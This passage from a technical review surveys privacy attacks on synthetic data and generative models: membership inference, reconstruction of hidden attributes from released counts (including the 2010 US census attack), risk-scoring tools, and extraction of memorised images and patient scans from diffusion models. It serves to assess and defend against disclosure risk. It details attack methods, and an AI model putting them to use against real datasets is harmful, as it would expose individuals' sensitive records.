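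Suppose the synthetic and auxiliary datasets have 10,000 records each. A typical patient has 40 synthetic records and 40 auxiliary records close to her, so her ratio is 1. A patient with a rare condition has 6 synthetic records and 2 auxiliary records close to him, so his ratio is 3. An attacker who used the ratio would suspect that the patient with the rare condition was in the original data, because he has three times as many synthetic records nearby as the auxiliary data would suggest. An attacker who looked only at the synthetic data would suspect the typical patient instead, because she has more synthetic records nearby.

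Earlier attacks looked only at the synthetic data. Van Breugel and colleagues show that such attacks miss unusual people whose records were in the original data, because they never class anyone in a sparse region as a member. Their results also depend on arbitrary choices, such as whether the publisher records income on a logarithmic scale, which changes the density around a person. Comparing the density in the synthetic data with the density in the population avoids this problem, because the change of scale multiplies both by the same factor and leaves their ratio the same.

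An experiment on about 40,000 heart failure patients used a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress records and generate new ones from the compressed versions. Half of the test patients were members. Among the 20% with the highest scores, DOMIAS was right about 86% of the time, compared with 51% to 75% for five earlier attacks. It was also much better at identifying a minority of patients who took a particular type of blood pressure drug than patients in general. Most of the earlier attacks had made that minority look safer than everyone else.

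The ratio is unreliable where there is little auxiliary data. In the example, there could easily have been one or four auxiliary records near the patient instead of two, which would have made the ratio 6 or 1.5. So the attack improved as the auxiliary data grew. It also improved with the number of synthetic records, which is a reason to publish only as many as users need.

### How much the attacker has to know

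A common objection to these attacks is that they assume an implausibly well-informed attacker. Shadow modelling needs a large auxiliary dataset, and people rarely have one for groups such as cancer patients or bank customers. *Finding Connections* also objects to the amount of computation it requires.

In *Synthetic is all you need*, Guépin, Meeus and colleagues (2023) tested how much the auxiliary data matters by having attackers use the publisher's synthetic records instead. One attacker can query the generator, so he draws 20,000 records from it and builds his shadow datasets from those. Another has only the 1,000 published synthetic records, so she trains her own generator on them and builds shadow datasets from its output. The tests used two datasets (Adult and a sample of the 2011 census of England and Wales) and two generators (a Bayesian network and Synthpop, which is based on decision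 trees), and targeted the ten most isolated records in each dataset.

| What the attacker has | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Real auxiliary data | 77.1% |
| Access to the generator | 65.5% |
| Only the published synthetic data | 62.8% |
| Synthetic data free of the target's influence (hypothetical) | 85.8% |

An accuracy of 62.8% is clearly better than guessing, but it is weak evidence about any one person and applies only to people selected for being vulnerable. The realistic attackers did worse because, if the target was in the original data, the published records already carry traces of her. Shadow datasets built from those records and meant to exclude her carry the traces too, so the classifier learns to recognise the effect of adding her a second time. To measure how much accuracy this loses, Guépin and colleagues tested a hypothetical attacker with synthetic records from a generator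 trained without the target's record. Accuracy rose above that of an attacker with real auxiliary data. No actual attacker can arrange this, but the result suggests that a method for removing the target's traces would make the realistic attackers much stronger.

DOMIAS can also work with very little information about the population. On Californian housing data, van Breugel and colleagues replaced the auxiliary dataset with the mean and standard deviation of a single column, median income. Such figures are easy to find, and the attack still beat versions that used the synthetic data alone. They also tested auxiliary data that included some patients without diabetes, although everyone in the original data had it, and found that a moderate mismatch weakened the attack only slightly.

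These results address only part of the objection. Guépin's attackers still know the fitting procedure, and every attack here assumes that the attacker has the target's complete and accurate record. Some attackers would have one, such as the insurer in Van Breugel and colleagues' example, which checks whether an applicant's record was used to make a local hospital's synthetic cancer dataset. A neighbour or a curious colleague would know a few fields at most. The tests also use candidates half of whom were in the original data, which is rarely the case in practice.

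At six hours of computing per record, an attacker could not practically check a whole hospital's records but could still check one politician's. Publishers cannot control what data others hold, and van Breugel and colleagues advise them to assume that the attacker can estimate the population accurately. A test under that assumption measures roughly the worst case, so it overstates the risk from an ordinary stranger.

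### Diffusion models and linked tables

Until 2025, most membership attacks on diffusion models had targeted images. *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (Shafieinejad, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research institute, organised to fill this gap. The competition ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and drew over 700 submissions from 71 participants. Its data came from Berka, a public database of about 5,300 clients of a Czech bank and their roughly one million transactions.

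The organisers trained each generator on 20,000 transactions. Participants received a list of transactions, half of them members, and had to say how confident they were that each one was in the training data. In the white-box tracks they had the generator itself. In the black-box tracks they had only its synthetic output. Everyone also got 30 shadow models with known training data. In half of the tracks the generator had learned a single table of transactions, and in the other half it had learned the linked tables about clients and their accounts as well. The score was the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 10%, so guessing would have scored 10%. One team, Tartan Federer, won all four tracks:

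| Data | With the generator | With synthetic output only |
|---|---|---|
| Single table | 46% | 25% |
| Linked tables | 35% | 23% |

The winning white-box attack works because a diffusion model's network tends to remove noise a little better from rows it was trained on. The attacker adds noise to the target's row, measures how well the network removes it, and repeats this with different noise and at different stages of the diffusion process. A small neural network, trained on the shadow models, turns the errors into a membership score. The team found that the choice of noise mattered a great deal, and that a method designed for images worked poorly on tables until they changed it.

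A false positive rate of 10% allows many false accusations when members are rare. With equal numbers of members and non-members, 82% of the winning white-box attack's accusations would be right, but if only one transaction in a hundred were a member, only about 4% would be. However, Yao and colleagues reran the winning attacks on ten diffusion models, with 200 members and 200 non-members for each, and set the threshold so high that the attack accused no non-members. It still found more than 10% of the members. Two hundred non-members are too few to establish a false positive rate as low as 0.1%, but the result suggests that the attack can identify some members with near certainty.

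The lower scores on linked tables are surprising because attackers there had more information and could have ignored the extra tables. In the white-box track with linked tables, only the winning entry did significantly better than guessing. According to *Finding Connections*, the winning team ignored the extra tables, and attempts to use them often made results worse.

All the tracks tested for single transactions, and a client of this bank has nearly 200 on average. A person usually cares whether her data as a whole was used. *Finding Connections* therefore treats all of one person's data, such as a customer's details and transactions, as one connected structure. Its attack, MT-MIA, takes the synthetic database and the target's linked rows as input. It uses a graph neural network to represent each person's rows together, then scores whether the target's structure was in the training data.

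The paper illustrates the difference with a constructed example of a customer table and a transaction table, in which the number of transactions per customer reveals membership. Someone who attacks one table at a time has to drop the transactions, keep one of them, or merge them into summary figures. All three options lose the signal, and such attacks did no better than guessing, while MT-MIA had an AUC of 99.9%. The researchers built this leak deliberately, so the figure doesn't show how common such leaks are, but they report that leading generators for linked tables leak in this way on real datasets too. A publisher who tests linked tables row by row will miss this kind of leak.

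### Cheaper tests for data holders

A data holder who wants to test a release before publishing it has an advantage over any attacker, since it knows who was in the original data. Pathak, Basak and Jana (2026), in *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators*, use this knowledge in a very quick test. For each real person, they find the distance $d$ to the nearest synthetic record. They then draw one smooth curve through the distances of members and another through those of people whom the generator never saw. For any distance, the heights of the two curves give a probability of membership:

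$$P(\text{member}\mid d)=\frac{f_{\text{member}}(d)}{f_{\text{member}}(d)+f_{\text{non-member}}(d)}$$

If members at a distance of 0.02 are three times as common as non-members, someone at that distance has a 75% probability of being a member. A variant for outsiders, who lack the true labels, starts by assuming that the people closest to the synthetic data are members. Pathak and colleagues estimate that the method is about 200,000 times faster than shadow modelling.

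The test's accuracy varied widely across six generators and four datasets. On MIMIC-IV, a collection of US hospital records, it ranged from 59% to 89%. On a larger version of the Texas hospital data, it reached 97.5% for the Bayesian network but only 50.5% for the diffusion model TabDDPM. The 97.5% figure warrants some caution because the network was trained on roughly 460,000 records, and overfitting usually decreases as training sets grow. The test compares one half of a dataset with the other, so any systematic difference between the halves would also raise the score.

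Scassola, Coser and Saccani (2026) propose another test in *ReMIA*. They work for Aindo, an Italian company that sells a synthetic data generator. The tester splits the people in the original data into two groups and trains the generator separately on each to produce two synthetic datasets. The tester then trains a classifier until it can tell the two synthetic datasets apart almost perfectly. Finally, the tester uses the classifier to sort the real people into their original groups. If it does this better than chance, the synthetic data has retained something specific to individual people in the original data.

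No real attacker would face this task, but it requires training the generator only twice, compared with 1,200 times for the shadow attack in the same paper. The table gives AUCs for generators trained on 1,000 records from the Adult dataset. Scassola and colleagues ran the shadow attack on both the most isolated person and a person of median isolation.

| Generator | ReMIA | DOMIAS | Shadow modelling, most isolated | Shadow modelling, median |
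|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 79% | 78% | 83% | 82% |
| Synthpop | 67% | 60% | 79% | 67% |
| Aindo's product | 60% | 54% | 63% | 54% |
| CTGAN | 53% | 51% | 59% | 54% |
| PrivBayes, differentially private, ε = 10 | 51% | 50% | 51% | 50% |
| TabDDPM | 50% | 50% | not run | not run |

ReMIA's scores correlated with the shadow attack's scores for the median person (0.64 across datasets and generators). They barely correlated with its scores for the most isolated person (0.17), and were 16 points lower than those on average. ReMIA is therefore a reasonable substitute for the resource-intensive shadow attack when testing typical records, but a poor one for the people most likely to be harmed.

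Scassola and colleagues also dispute Stadler and colleagues' conclusion about usefulness. In their tests, some generators gave more realistic data at the same level of risk than a method that adds noise to each value. Van Breugel and colleagues had found the same for some generators. The disagreement is limited because Stadler and colleagues compared synthetic data with grouping and deleting records, and neither they nor Scassola and colleagues tested the other's alternative.

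### When attacks do no better than guessing

Several of these scores are close to 50%, but this does not prove that the data is safe to publish, because there are at least three other possible explanations.

An attack may fail because it is too weak. In a 2020 competition on synthetic data, no attacker beat guessing on even half of the datasets, and van Breugel and colleagues argue that results like this gave a false impression of privacy. Stadler and colleagues attacked randomly chosen people, who seemed almost perfectly safe when the synthetic data came from a Bayesian network trained on 1,000 records from the Adult dataset. Six years later, Scassola and colleagues attacked a person of median isolation, also with a Bayesian network and 1,000 records from Adult, and got an AUC of 82%. The networks may explain some of the difference, since Stadler and colleagues let each column depend on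 only one other. But their attack also used ten shadow models and simple features, while the later one used over a thousand training runs and counted matches with the target.

An attack may also fail because the generator learned too little to leak anything. TabDDPM scored 50% in the ReMIA tests, although the MIDST attacks succeeded against diffusion models trained on 20,000 bank transactions. Scassola and colleagues report that every generator without a significant privacy risk in their tests produced poor data.

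Finally, the average risk can look low even when a few people are badly exposed. Four of the six generators that Pathak and colleagues tested on UK census data came within 0.1 percentage points of 50%. Each had trained on about 285,000 people, and van Breugel and colleagues also found that attacks on large training sets drop to almost 50%. These results suggest that a typical person in a large dataset runs little risk from these attacks, but the most isolated people in the census may still be at risk. Shadow modelling could test them individually, but the studies that used it to find such people mostly had training sets of 1,000 records. The strongest evidence of exposure therefore comes from datasets much smaller than many that hospitals and census offices want to release.

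## Inferring a missing attribute and rebuilding records from released statistics

An attacker who knows most of a person's record may try to infer a missing field, such as a diagnosis. With enough published counts, the attacker may be able to do this for everyone in the dataset at once. The harm is harder to measure than for membership inference, because a guess about a person may have been correct even without her record in the data.

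### When a correct guess is a leak

Suppose a hospital's records show that 30% of heavy smokers over 60 have chronic lung disease, compared with 10% of everyone over 60. An insurer who reads this will raise its estimate of the risk for every heavy smoker over 60, including those who have never been to the hospital. That may cost them money, but the hospital could prevent it only by suppressing the finding. Researchers therefore define the leak as what an attacker learns from a person's own record. They measure it as the probability the attacker assigns to the person's true attribute when the data include that record, minus the probability the attacker would assign if the hospital had left it out.

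For example, a hospital's data might include 1,000 heavy smokers over 60, 300 of whom have the disease, including a 93-year-old woman. The hospital could publish the overall rate, or a table by village and age group in which she is the only heavy smoker over 90 in her village.

| Release | Her record included | Her record left out | Leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rate | 30% | 29.93% | 0.07 points |
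| Table by village and age | 100% | about 30% | about 70 points |

Without her, her cell in the detailed table is empty, and the attacker has to fall back on the overall rate.

An attacker can guess a person's attribute with high accuracy even when the released data leak nothing about that person. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Lincoln County, West Virginia, where 96.7% of residents described themselves as white in the 2020 census. Anyone who guesses that a resident is white will be right 96.7% of the time, whether or not that resident filled in the form.

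### Predicting the field or looking it up

The simplest attack trains a model on the released records to predict a sensitive field from the other fields, then applies it to the target's known fields. Stadler and colleagues tried this on the five outliers from the Texas hospital data, with length of stay and race as the sensitive fields, and compared the attacker's success with and without the patient in the data. For length of stay, synthetic data removed almost all of the leak for all five patients, while the older procedure of grouping and deleting records barely helped three of them. For race, synthetic data seemed to bring little benefit. For one patient they examined more closely, the attacker could guess race nearly as well from records that did not include the patient. Even the original records would have leaked little about that field, so there was little for synthetic data to remove.

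Another simple attack finds the synthetic record closest to the target on the known fields and copies its value for the missing one. This works best when the generator has produced near-copies of real records. Neither attack combines the hundreds of counts in a release, which all describe the same people and can together reveal what no single count does.

### Turning counts into equations

Suppose a clinic has five patients, and an attacker knows everything about them except who has diabetes.

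| Patient | Sex | Age | Smoker | Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | woman | over 60 | no | country |
| Ben | man | under 60 | yes | town |
| Cat | woman | under 60 | yes | country |
| Dan | man | over 60 | no | country |
| Eli | man | under 60 | no | town |

The clinic publishes a large synthetic dataset in which 55% of the women have diabetes. The attacker knows that there are two real women, so about 0.55 × 2 = 1.1 of them should have it. Let $a$ be 1 if Ana has diabetes and 0 if she does not, and likewise for the others. The attacker repeats the calculation for other groups and gets five noisy equations:

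$$\begin{aligned}
a+c&\approx 1.1 &&\text{(women)}\\
a+d&\approx 0.9 &&\text{(over 60)}\\
b+c&\approx 1.0 &&\text{(smokers)}\\
b+e&\approx 1.0 &&\text{(town)}\\
a+b+c+d+e&\approx 2.1 &&\text{(everyone)}
\end{aligned}$$

Each pair seems to contain one person with diabetes, so no single equation shows who has it. But adding the equations for women, over-60s and townspeople counts Ana twice and everyone else once. The sum is 3.0, and subtracting the total of 2.1 leaves 0.9 for Ana. The remaining equations then give 0.8 for Ben, 0.2 each for Cat and Eli, and 0 for Dan. Rounding these values to 0 or 1 indicates that Ana and Ben have diabetes.

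With 1,000 people and thousands of counts, the equations contradict each other and have no exact solution. The attacker instead looks for the values that fit best:

$$\min_{0\le t_i\le 1}\;\sum_{j}\Big|\,c_j-\sum_{i\in G_j}t_i\,\Big|$$

Here $t_i$ is the guess for person $i$, $G_j$ is a group of people who share certain known attributes, and $c_j$ is the estimated number of people in $G_j$ with the secret attribute. This problem is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

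Annamalai, Gadotti and Rocher built this attack in *A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data* (2023) and tested it on two datasets. In data from the American Community Survey, a large US household survey, the secret attribute was sex. In records of calls to the San Francisco fire department, it was whether the responding unit offered advanced life support. They defined each group by two known attributes, because using one gave too few equations and using three made the groups so small that the counts were very noisy. Even with 100,000 equations, the attack took less than half an hour on one server.

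For each trial, the researchers drew 1,000 records and picked a random target whose known attributes were unique. They replaced the target's secret attribute with the result of a coin flip before running the generator. Patterns in other people's data can't help predict a coin flip, so an attacker without the release would be right 50% of the time, and any accuracy above that is a leak from the target's own record. They ran 500 trials for each setting.

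The attack did best against RAP, an algorithm that adjusts an artificial table until its marginals match the real ones as closely as possible.

| Synthetic records released | Survey data | Fire department data |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55.4% | 54.8% |
| 1,000 | 72.2% | 73.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 87.4% | 94.8% |

Larger releases reveal more because the sampling noise in each count averages out. At a million records, the attack on RAP was up to 9.6 percentage points more accurate than predicting the field or looking it up. The attack also worked on a Bayesian network. It did no better than guessing against CTGAN, but CTGAN's counts were always off by more than 20% on average. No generator without differential privacy kept both its average error below 20% and the best attack's accuracy below 60%.

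These targets were ordinary records, not outliers. Almost all the random people Stadler and colleagues tested for membership seemed safe, but a generator that reproduces many counts accurately can leak a field of almost anyone's record. The attacker must know every other field for all 1,000 people, an assumption that *Anonymization*, a review of the field, calls an important limitation of such attacks. Annamalai and colleagues reply that agencies sometimes publish the same people's data twice. For example, the US Survey of Income and Program Participation appears both as individual records and as a synthetic dataset that adds tax data, which is more sensitive.

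### Why too many accurate answers reveal the data

The attack builds on a result that Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in 2003. In their setting, a database has one secret yes/no column. For any group of people an attacker names, the publisher says how many have a "yes", with an error of at most $E$. The attacker searches for a column of yeses and noes that matches every answer to within $E$. At least one such column exists, because the true column meets this condition.

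If the attacker's column wrongly gives a "yes" to $k$ people, then among exactly those people the true count is 0 and the attacker's count is $k$. The published answer for that group is within $E$ of both counts, so $k$ is at most $2E$. The same argument applies to people who wrongly get a "no", so the attacker is wrong about at most $4E$ people in total. With 1,000 people and published answers off by up to 10, the attacker gets at least 960 people right.

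Asking about every possible group among 1,000 people would take $2^{1000}$ questions, but Dinur and Nissim showed that far fewer are enough if the errors are well below $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of people. An attacker can then rebuild nearly the whole column from answers about random groups, and the number of groups needed grows only a little faster than $n$. For 1,000 people, $\sqrt{n}$ is about 32. The count of people with a common attribute would vary by about 16 anyway, depending on who is in the sample. To prevent this attack, a publisher who answers thousands of these questions has to add errors at least roughly as large as that natural variation.

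The theorem assumes that the attacker can name the people in each group, but a published table does not identify them. Shiva Kasiviswanathan and colleagues later avoided this problem by assuming that the attacker knows everyone's other attributes and can work out who falls into each cell of a marginal. Annamalai and colleagues applied the idea to synthetic data by treating the difference between a synthetic count and the real one as the publisher's error.

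### Rebuilding the 2010 US census

The best-known demonstration is an attack that the US Census Bureau ran on its own publications. The 2010 census produced more than 150 billion statistics, many of them for census blocks, the smallest areas, some with a single resident. Abowd and colleagues used 34 of the 180 sets of tables, covering sex, age, race and Hispanic ethnicity.

The tables for one block in Yankton, South Dakota, show a single resident, a white, non-Hispanic man aged 25 to 29. Larger blocks require combining tables. One in Jefferson County, Alabama, has 16 residents, 12 black and 4 white. A table of sex by age shows one man aged 67 to 69, and a separate table for white residents also shows one man of that age, so anyone who knows his address, sex and age learns that he is white. For the rest of the country, the researchers used software to search for a set of complete records that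 reproduces every published count.

They also calculated how much any two solutions for a block could differ. In 70% of blocks, with 97 million residents, only one set of records fits the tables when ages are grouped as in the block tables. An outsider can identify these blocks from public data alone, and so knows which reconstructed records match the data used to make the tables. Those records are not always the true ones, because the Bureau had swapped some households between areas to protect their privacy before making the tables.

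The rebuilt records have no names, so the researchers matched them by block, sex and age to commercial files that included names and addresses, then read off each person's race and ethnicity. They compared the results with two ways of guessing based only on the mix of people in the block. The most exposed people in this table live in a block with only one solution, share their sex and age group with nobody else there, and are not of the block's most common race or ethnicity.

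| Method | Correct, everyone | Correct, most exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 41.2% | 95.4% |
| Always guess the block's most common answer | 45.9% | 3.3% |
| Guess in proportion to the block's mix | 39.9% | 20.9% |

In the most exposed group, the attack made 587,000 guesses and got 560,000 right. These guesses relied on commercial files that were often out of date. When the researchers instead used accurate addresses and ages from the census itself, the attack made 2.4 million guesses about people in this group and was right 95.2% of the time.

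The Bureau first released results in 2019 and later reported them in a lawsuit seeking to stop it from using differential privacy. Critics focused on the overall figures. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, simulated random populations and argued that chance would produce most of the matches. They likened the Bureau's test to a clinical trial without a control group. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* used the most common answer in each block as its guess and called this method a "simple inference non-attack" because census data are supposed to support such inferences.

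The middle column of the table supports the critics. For the population as a whole, the reconstruction did worse than always guessing the most common answer. But a guess based on the neighbours fails for people who differ from them, and these are the people whose answers the tables reveal. If the only man aged 67 to 69 in the Alabama block had not taken part in the census, there would be no record to match to him. Abowd and colleagues found that 44% of the population are, like him, the only person of their sex and age range in their block.

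The 95% figure needs some care because the Bureau used the confidential answers to pick out people who differ from their neighbours, which an outsider could not do. An outsider would have to rely on the rebuilt records, where swapping would sometimes make a typical resident look unusual. Guessing the most common answer was also bound to fail for this group, whose members all gave a different answer. Proportional guessing, at 21%, is a fairer comparison.

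Muralidhar (2022) objected in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and that each would assign different identities. Abowd and colleagues calculated that 97 million people live in blocks where only one reconstruction fits, so the objection doesn't apply to them. Muralidhar and Josep Domingo-Ferrer also argued that properly protected tables suppress risky cells, but *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) points out that the Bureau suppressed no cells in these tables.

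Critics also note that the harm remains hypothetical. *It's None of Their Damn Business* reports that there is no documented case of an outsider using the census to reveal an identified person's answers. Ruggles adds that an investigator would give up after finding that most of the rebuilt data were wrong. This argument is weak because the investigator can tell which blocks have only one solution. Race may also be less sensitive than other things in the census tables, such as whether a couple is of the same sex, a child is adopted, or a household has more people than its lease allows.

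The Bureau tested two defences by applying them to the 2010 data. Swapping half of all households still left the attack 76.4% accurate for the most exposed group. The differentially private method it used in 2020 reduced accuracy to 21.7%, about the same as proportional guessing.

Publishing synthetic records instead of tables would not have helped if the records matched the tables, because an attacker can recompute the tables from the records. *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* (Dick, Dwork and colleagues, 2022) makes this point and describes an attack that works even when many datasets fit the published counts. The attack runs RAP repeatedly from random starting points to produce many different datasets that match the counts, then ranks each row by how often it appears. Because the real census records are confidential, the researchers tested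 the attack on artificial records that the Census Bureau had released.

When the researchers left out the block column, more than 90% of their attack's top-ranked rows were in the target data, even when the number of rows they counted was half the number of distinct rows in the data. Drawing rows from people in the same county, state or country did worse than the attack. Drawing from the other half of the same neighbourhood did better, although no real attacker would have such a sample. When the attack started from that sample, it did better than drawing from the sample.

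### Scoring a release with a control group

A data holder who wants to measure these risks needs a substitute for the coin flip, since it cannot randomise a field in the data it plans to publish. Giomi, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Quantifying Privacy Risk in Synthetic Data*, use a control group. Their open-source tool, Anonymeter, sets aside some real records before training the generator, then runs three attacks that correspond to the risks European regulators consider when judging anonymity:

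- Singling out looks for combinations of values that occur only once in the synthetic data, such as a man of 65 in a certain postcode who has had four heart attacks, and guesses that exactly one real person matches.
- Linkability starts with two lists that cover the same people but have different columns. If a person's entries in both lists have the same closest synthetic record, the attacker links them.
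- Inference copies the missing value from the closest synthetic record.

The tool runs each attack on people in the training data and on people in the control group, and reports

$$R=\frac{r_{\text{train}}-r_{\text{control}}}{1-r_{\text{control}}},$$

where $r$ is the share of correct guesses. Suppose an attack is right about 90% of the people in the training data and 80% of those in the control group. The general patterns in the data explain the 80%, and the leak accounts for 10 of the remaining 20 points, so $R$ is 0.5. In the smoking example the attack would do equally well on both groups, and $R$ would be zero.

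To check the score, the researchers mixed real training records into a release in known proportions. The measured risk rose in step with the proportion of real records and usually matched it once the attacker knew 10 to 20 fields. The exception was linkability risk, which stayed at 20% or less on the Adult census data even when a large share of the release was real, probably because many people in that dataset look alike. Anonymeter also compares each attack with random guessing and discards the result if the attack does no better, so that an attack that could never have worked does not count as evidence of safety.

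The control group corrects for what the attacker could learn from other people, but it does not compensate for a weak attack. Giomi and colleagues say their scores are lower bounds. Their inference attack is a form of the lookup that linear reconstruction outperformed, so a dataset with an inference score near zero could still leak seriously through the counts.

The score is also an average over randomly chosen people, so it can hide a leak that affects only a few of them. With 2,000 targets, the margin of error on a success rate near 50% is about 2 percentage points, but leaking all the data of ten targets would raise the rate by at most half a point. Leaks of rare values are just as easy to miss. If 5% of patients are HIV-positive, guessing "negative" for everyone scores 95% on the control group, and a release that exposed one in five of the HIV-positive patients would raise the success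 rate on the training data to only 96%. The formula would give a risk of 0.2, but Giomi and colleagues excluded runs in which the control attack was right more than 90% of the time, because such small differences are hard to measure reliably with 2,000 targets. Weighting each correct guess by the rarity of the value, as Golob and colleagues do, would make this leak much easier to see.

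## When generators copy real images and text

The attacks on tables reconstruct a record from many small traces. Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to do this, because the generator has output a near copy of a real record. This happens through memorisation, when a model retains details of particular training records. Memorisation matters most for images and text, where a single item can reveal a great deal about one person.

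### Why training can end in copying

While a diffusion model trains, the software adds noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to a training image, which gives a noisy image $z$, and the network has to guess the original. For a finite set of training images $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the guess with the lowest average error has an exact formula:

$$\hat{x}(z)=\sum_{i} w_i\,x_i,\qquad w_i\propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z-x_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

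The best guess is a weighted average of the training images, with those closest to $z$ weighted most. Usually one image gets nearly all the weight. Suppose the 3,072 colour values of two CIFAR-10 photographs typically differ by 0.3, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to one of them. Although the noise is three times as large as the difference, the original photograph typically gets about $10^{60}$ times the weight of the other. A network that reached the lowest possible error would therefore generate almost only its training images.

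Real networks produce new images because they fall short of that optimum. They have a limited number of weights for all the images, and training stops early. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on what makes networks more likely to copy. A small dataset leaves more weights for each image, and long training gives the network time to use them. An image that occurs many times counts many times towards the error, so memorising it reduces the error more. Models also memorise under-represented classes more than common ones, probably because the network has few similar images from which to learn a shared pattern. Captions, even random ones, also increase memorisation because they give each image its own label.

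GANs are less prone to copying because the network that makes the images never receives a real one, only the other network's scores. Language models, like diffusion models, are also prone to copying. They learn to predict the next piece of a text, and the surest way to predict an arbitrary string, such as an account number, is to store it.

### Extracting photographs

The best-known demonstration of copying used public images. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nasr, Hayes and colleagues attacked Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text prompts and was trained on 160 million captioned images. They chose the 350,000 training images with the most near-duplicates and generated 500 images from each caption, for a total of 175 million. A prompt normally produces a different image each time, so they treated ten or more nearly identical images among the 500 as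 a sign of copying.

"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" counted a generated picture as a copy only if its pixels were almost the same as those of a training image. On a scale from 0 to 1, a generated portrait of the evangelist Ann Graham Lotz was 0.031 away from a real photograph of her. A generated picture of Barack Obama was easy to recognise but did not count, because it was more than 0.3 away from every training image. Under this strict standard, the attackers extracted over a hundred images from Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen combined, including photographs of individual people. This was a very small number for so much computing, and the attackers knew the captions.

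The same researchers also trained hundreds of diffusion models on CIFAR-10, which has no captions, and recovered 1,280 of its 50,000 photographs. The diffusion models leaked more than twice as much as GANs. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that the recovery relied on a training set the researchers could search and on several models trained on different parts of it. A data holder could run such a test before a release, but an outsider usually could not.

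### Copies of patients' scans

Medical datasets are much smaller than 160 million images. *Beware of diffusion models for synthesizing medical images* (2023) compared a diffusion model with a GAN on brain MRI scans and chest X-rays. The diffusion model was much more prone to memorising its training images. The researchers had suspected memorisation because networks they trained to outline structures in scans learned as well from a diffusion model's images as from real ones.

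Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, measured how many patients this affects. They trained generators on four sets of scans and generated as many synthetic scans as there were real ones. To find copies, they trained a second network to treat a scan and its flipped, rotated or contrast-adjusted versions as the same. They then measured how similar each training scan was to the closest real scan outside the training set, and set the threshold for a copy at the similarity that only 5% of training scans exceeded. A synthetic scan above the threshold therefore resembled a training scan more closely than another real scan usually would.

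| Scans | Number in training | Training scans memorised | Synthetic scans that were copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary CT | 242 | 41–44% | 83–92% |
| Knee MRI | 904 | 40–48% | 76–87% |
| Brain MRI | 1,000 | 25–31% | 37–51% |
| X-ray | 10,000 | 33% | 55% |

The ranges cover two diffusion models. On average, the models memorised 37.2% of training scans, and 68.7% of synthetic scans were copies. These averages give the two models trained on 242 CT scans twice the weight of the one trained on 10,000 X-rays. False alarms explain little of the result. When Dar and colleagues ran the test on scans the generators had never seen, it flagged 2.2% of brain scans and 5.9% of X-rays.

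Most copies were not perfect. Two experts graded 50 of the flagged X-rays, and each judged that six were not copies. Of the rest, one expert called six exact copies and the other called 13 exact. The others had small differences, such as missing vessels or missing foreign objects. That lowers the risk a little, since a foreign object could help somebody recognise a patient's X-ray. Brain scans are harder to disguise. Scardace and colleagues cite research that matched people by their brain anatomy with 100% accuracy, although an attacker would need another scan with a name attached. *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a user asks for an ordinary brain scan, with no patient in mind, and receives a near copy of a real one.

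Dar and colleagues trained models on 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 X-rays, showing each one the same number of times. As the dataset grew, the share of X-rays memorised fell from 54% to 18%, but the number memorised rose from about 2,700 to 3,500. When they instead kept the total number of training steps fixed, the share for 20,000 X-rays was only 5.7%. Copying increased throughout training, but a standard measure of X-ray image quality stopped improving after 33,000 steps. Randomly flipping and slightly rotating the X-rays during training cut memorisation from 33% to 6%, but the same changes barely helped with the CT scans and can make images less realistic.

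### What happens to one unusual patient

In *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging*, Dombrowski and Kainz (2026) planted a distinctive mark in a single chest X-ray, trained diffusion models on datasets of different sizes, and generated 30,000 X-rays from each model.

| X-rays in training | Generated copies of the marked X-ray |
|---|---|
| 875 | 47 |
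| 1,750 | 5 |
| 3,500 | 1 |
| 7,001 or more | 0 |

If the smallest model had only copied its training images at random, it would have copied the marked one about 34 times. The models almost always either left out the mark or reproduced the X-ray that contained it, rather than putting the mark on an invented patient.

A second experiment used models that generate X-rays from the wording of a radiologist's report, trained on about 38,000 images. When a mark appeared in 20 images with unusually worded reports, prompts with that wording reproduced the mark 195 times, close to the 200 expected of a model that copied its training data, and 180 of these outputs were copies of whole images. The mark never reappeared when the 20 images had a very common report, or when it was in only one image, whatever the wording. This suggests that the rarest records are not always in the most danger. An unusual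 prompt can retrieve a stored image, but the models had lost features that were unique to one image. Dombrowski and Kainz advise against free-text prompts that contain rare names or phrases, and prefer plain labels or outlines.

Dombrowski and Kainz's results look more reassuring than those of Dar and colleagues, who found 33% of 10,000 X-rays memorised. This is partly because Dombrowski and Kainz followed only one X-ray, so a model could have copied many others without affecting their count. They also warn that finding no copies does not prove that there are none. Their separate measure of a model's capacity to memorise was still high at 7,001 X-rays. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) notes that memorisation in generators of skin images has not been measured.

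### Digits that give a table away

Language models that write a table's rows as text can memorise strings of digits just as they can memorise sentences. Suppose a real customer has an income of 48,213.57 and a balance of 9,306.42, and a synthetic row has 18,213.57 and 9,306.42. The rows differ by only one character of text, but they would pass as different people in a column-by-column comparison, the usual evidence of safety, because the incomes are 30,000 apart.

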